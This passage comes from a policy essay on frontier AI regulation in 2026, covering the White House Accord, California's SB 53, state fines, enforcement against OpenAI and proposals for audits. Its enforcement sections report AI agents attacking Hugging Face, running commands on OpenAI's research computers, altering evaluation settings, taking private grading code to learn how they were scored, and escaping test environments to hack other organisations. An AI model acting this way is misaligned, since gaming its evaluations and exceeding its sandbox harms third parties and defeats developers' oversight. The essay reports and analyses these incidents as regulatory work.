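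The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI, is more public. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards. Duball describes the accord as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Basu (2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

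Under the Accord, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported. The companies also set January dates for board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Anyone will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor by the deadline, an improvement on the 2023 White House commitments, which nobody monitored. But a company that misses the deadline faces only embarrassment and the president's displeasure unless the White House gives the Accord legal force, which it has considered doing, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

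The White House has also proposed pre-empting state AI laws in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), though Congress had not enacted the proposal when archivists copied the text in July. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress pre-empted the state laws without replacing them with something comparable, the practices those laws cover would depend on promises again.

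### How much does a fine deter?

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in late November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that *Fortune* summarised. At that rate the company earns about $95,000 a minute, and the maximum penalties compare with its revenue as follows:

| Penalty | Amount | Share of $50 billion | Equivalent revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation in California, or a first in New York or Illinois | $1 million | 0.002% | About 10 minutes |
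| A later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 0.006% | About 32 minutes |
| The EU's 3% | $1.5 billion | 3% | About 11 days |

The American fines take the largest share of revenue from the smallest companies they cover. For a developer with annual revenue of just over $500 million, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of that revenue, or what it takes in over about 17 hours.

A company interested only in money will break a rule if its gain exceeds q × F + L, where q is the chance of a fine, F is the fine, and L is everything else it would lose. A $1 million fine, California's maximum for one violation, cannot alone deter a breach worth more than that, even if the company is certain to be fined. A 1% chance of a $1.5 billion fine has an expected cost of $15 million, fifteen times California's maximum.

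Legislators had considered larger fines. California cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the amendments. New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even $10 million would have been less than two hours of OpenAI's revenue. A commentary in the New York Law Journal (2025) called the final stakes "modest".

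The other losses, L, probably matter more to a large company. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists lost goodwill and lawsuits by whistleblowers who suffer retaliation. An official finding that a company broke a safety law could also worry its investors, insurers and business customers, though xAI lost little business when it broke its own limit. SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and amendments removed the protections for contractors. An engineer elsewhere in the company has to rely on California's older whistleblower law.

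In Europe, the Commission's power to restrict a model may deter companies more than the fine. A company that expects to dominate a market can afford to lose eleven days' revenue, but exclusion would keep it from dominating that market.

### Enforcement so far

In February 2026, the Midas Project first accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, over a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had released the model without extra safeguards that its Preparedness Framework seemed to require for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model could not do. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that it didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have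 clarified the rules before the release rather than after, according to Fortune.

A second, simpler allegation came in September. In May, OpenAI had promised in its Frontier Governance Framework to rate each new model from one to three on four kinds of risk: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI published no ratings for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

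OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted particular legal requirements. It had published assessments of the models under the older framework, including Astra's "Critical" rating for hacking. But the Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, and OpenAI had presented the newer one as covering that risk.

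On the published facts, the Midas Project has the better argument. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and to summarise the catastrophic risk assessments they make under them. Even if OpenAI rated the models privately, its reports should have summarised at least the ratings for catastrophic risks. If a court counted the four missing ratings for each of the three releases as 12 separate violations, the maximum fine would be $12 million, or about two hours of OpenAI's revenue. Only California's attorney general can seek that fine, so the Midas Project can't sue OpenAI under this law.

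The attack on Hugging Face is a harder test because it caused real harm. METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI said that on 19 July five agents also ran commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. It called the break-in a "warning shot".

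Yet the attack may not have been a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. Most parts of the law's definition require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The remaining part covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It makes an exception for evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI was evaluating hacking, not deception of its own staff, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the exception applies. Legislators had narrowed parts of the definition to incidents that cause actual harm. In August OpenAI asked for a stronger law, saying that the rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune.

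California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging, according to the *Los Angeles Times*, that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If a court agrees, it will be judging OpenAI by what a careful company should have done, regardless of what its own framework said. That standard would be stricter than anything in SB 53's rules on frameworks. But the suit came four months after the attack became public, and a judgment could take years.

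The EU may act next. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Anthropic's models had compromised three organisations as early as April, according to Captain Compliance's *AI Labs Want to Slow Risky Model Testing*.

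The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, Europe's large fines may not apply to tests inside a company. California does have rules on internal use, but it can enforce them only with small fines.

### Three norm-breakers under the rules

If xAI, a large American company, released Grok 4 today without a report, it would probably be breaking California law. It would also probably break the law by releasing a model that exceeded a limit in its framework, as Grok Code Fast 1 did. xAI could not claim to be too small for these rules, because SpaceX's revenue counts towards the threshold. But it could lawfully adopt a framework with no numerical limits, as it has done, or release a model with dangerous hacking abilities to everyone at once. If it sold that model in Europe, the European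 Commission could object to the risk itself.

A start-up might raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model while its revenue is still below SB 53's threshold for large developers. It would still have to report critical incidents and publish a basic report with the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It would not need a safety framework or a summary of catastrophic risks. SB 53's civil fines apply only to large developers, so the start-up would not face them even if it neglected these basic duties.

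A start-up whose revenue rose from $50 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would also gain time, because it would not count as large until January 2028. California's legislators knew about this gap and wrote that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks that needed further legislation. The original version of New York's RAISE Act defined large developers by computing rather than revenue and might have covered such a company. The EU does so already, and its minimum cap on fines of €15 million would be 15% of turnover for a company with sales of €100 million.

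SB 53 can apply to a foreign developer that releases open weights. The law counts making a model available for copying or modification as deployment, so releasing weights can trigger the same duties as a commercial launch, and its definition of a developer doesn't exclude foreigners. Alibaba, for example, has revenue far above the law's $500 million threshold. The duties would apply if it used enough computing power to train the model, though outsiders may struggle to establish how much it used. Z.ai might fall below the revenue threshold.

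A Californian court could fine a Chinese developer with no American office but might be unable to collect. Clearview disputed European regulators' authority over it, and such a developer would have even less reason to pay. The EU requires foreign developers of models with systemic risk to appoint a representative in Europe, even if they publish the weights. The Commission could order a model off the European market, but copies people had already downloaded would keep working. SB 53 puts no duty on an American cloud company that only hosts someone else's model, although the law would be much easier to enforce against that company.

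### Proposals for stronger rules

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their companies. The government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. The law would move the final decision on some models from chief executives to officials, which no state law does. Amodei opposes a general pause.

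Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. Amodei's company would be among those best able to pay for compliance. If the rules cost every developer $20 million a year, a company earning $50 billion would spend 0.04% of its revenue on them, while one earning $500 million would spend 4%.

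Exempting small companies, as the state laws largely do, answers much of this objection but brings back the gap for start-ups. It would be better to base the duties on what a model can do and have the government pay for small companies' tests. Whatever his motives, the delay Amodei proposes would also restrain Anthropic, because it depends heavily on its models for research.

The waiting period has a different weakness, which is that foreign rivals could catch up if only American companies had to wait. Mark Zuckerberg argued in the summer that delaying American releases by even a month could erode the country's lead, according to Captain Compliance. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind, about as long as the proposed wait. But Amodei's rule would delay only the use of a model to build its successor. The company could still sell the model in the meantime, so the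 loss would be smaller than that comparison suggests.

A government could also misuse the power to block training. Captain Compliance reports that the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to some Anthropic models and then relented, and that people in the industry found its actions unpredictable. A blocking power would need published criteria and a right of appeal. Otherwise, developers might worry more about staying in the government's favour than about following its safety rules.

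Independent audits are less controversial. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* requires that auditors have access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted documents. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits starting in 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law left out that requirement.

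The Illinois auditor will check whether a company complied with the law and its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough, so a developer that promises little could pass easily. Developers will also choose and pay their own auditors, and can hire different ones the next year. A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would reduce this conflict of interest by having the federal government license and oversee the auditors, according to DLA Piper (2026).

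A shortage of expertise is harder to solve. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's proposal for federal rules that would include audits and override state laws. It finds that there is no established body of certified assessors and no agreed way to measure loss of control, self-improvement, or even many dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. If Congress removed the state laws at once and the new system took years to build, neither would protect the public in the meantime. This is a strong argument for delaying the override of state laws, but a weaker argument against starting audits, because assessors will learn to do them partly by trying. Nuclear operators developed their inspections in much the same way, backed by a regulator.

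The lawmakers who wrote the three state laws don't think their laws are enough. They have asked the leading companies for an agreement, verified by third parties, so that the companies act immediately instead of racing while governments catch up, according to Capitol Releases. The agreement would cover only the companies that signed it, and they would need to avoid the antitrust risks of a joint delay.

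In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and urge institutional reform. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on people and organisations than on the technology. Resilience includes faster software repairs, better protection for hospitals and power grids, and laboratories that can detect an outbreak early. These measures help even when a developer ignores every convention or is beyond every regulator's reach, so they are especially useful against misuse of open-weight models.

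Trump's June order includes one such measure, telling the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to form a voluntary clearinghouse with industry to find and fix software flaws. It will have to work quickly to succeed, since GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had installed them. Resilience takes years to build in hospitals and small businesses that still run old software, but the head start from staged access has lately lasted only a few months. Resilience would also do less to stop a developer from losing control of a model inside its own computers, where the company's own defences come first.
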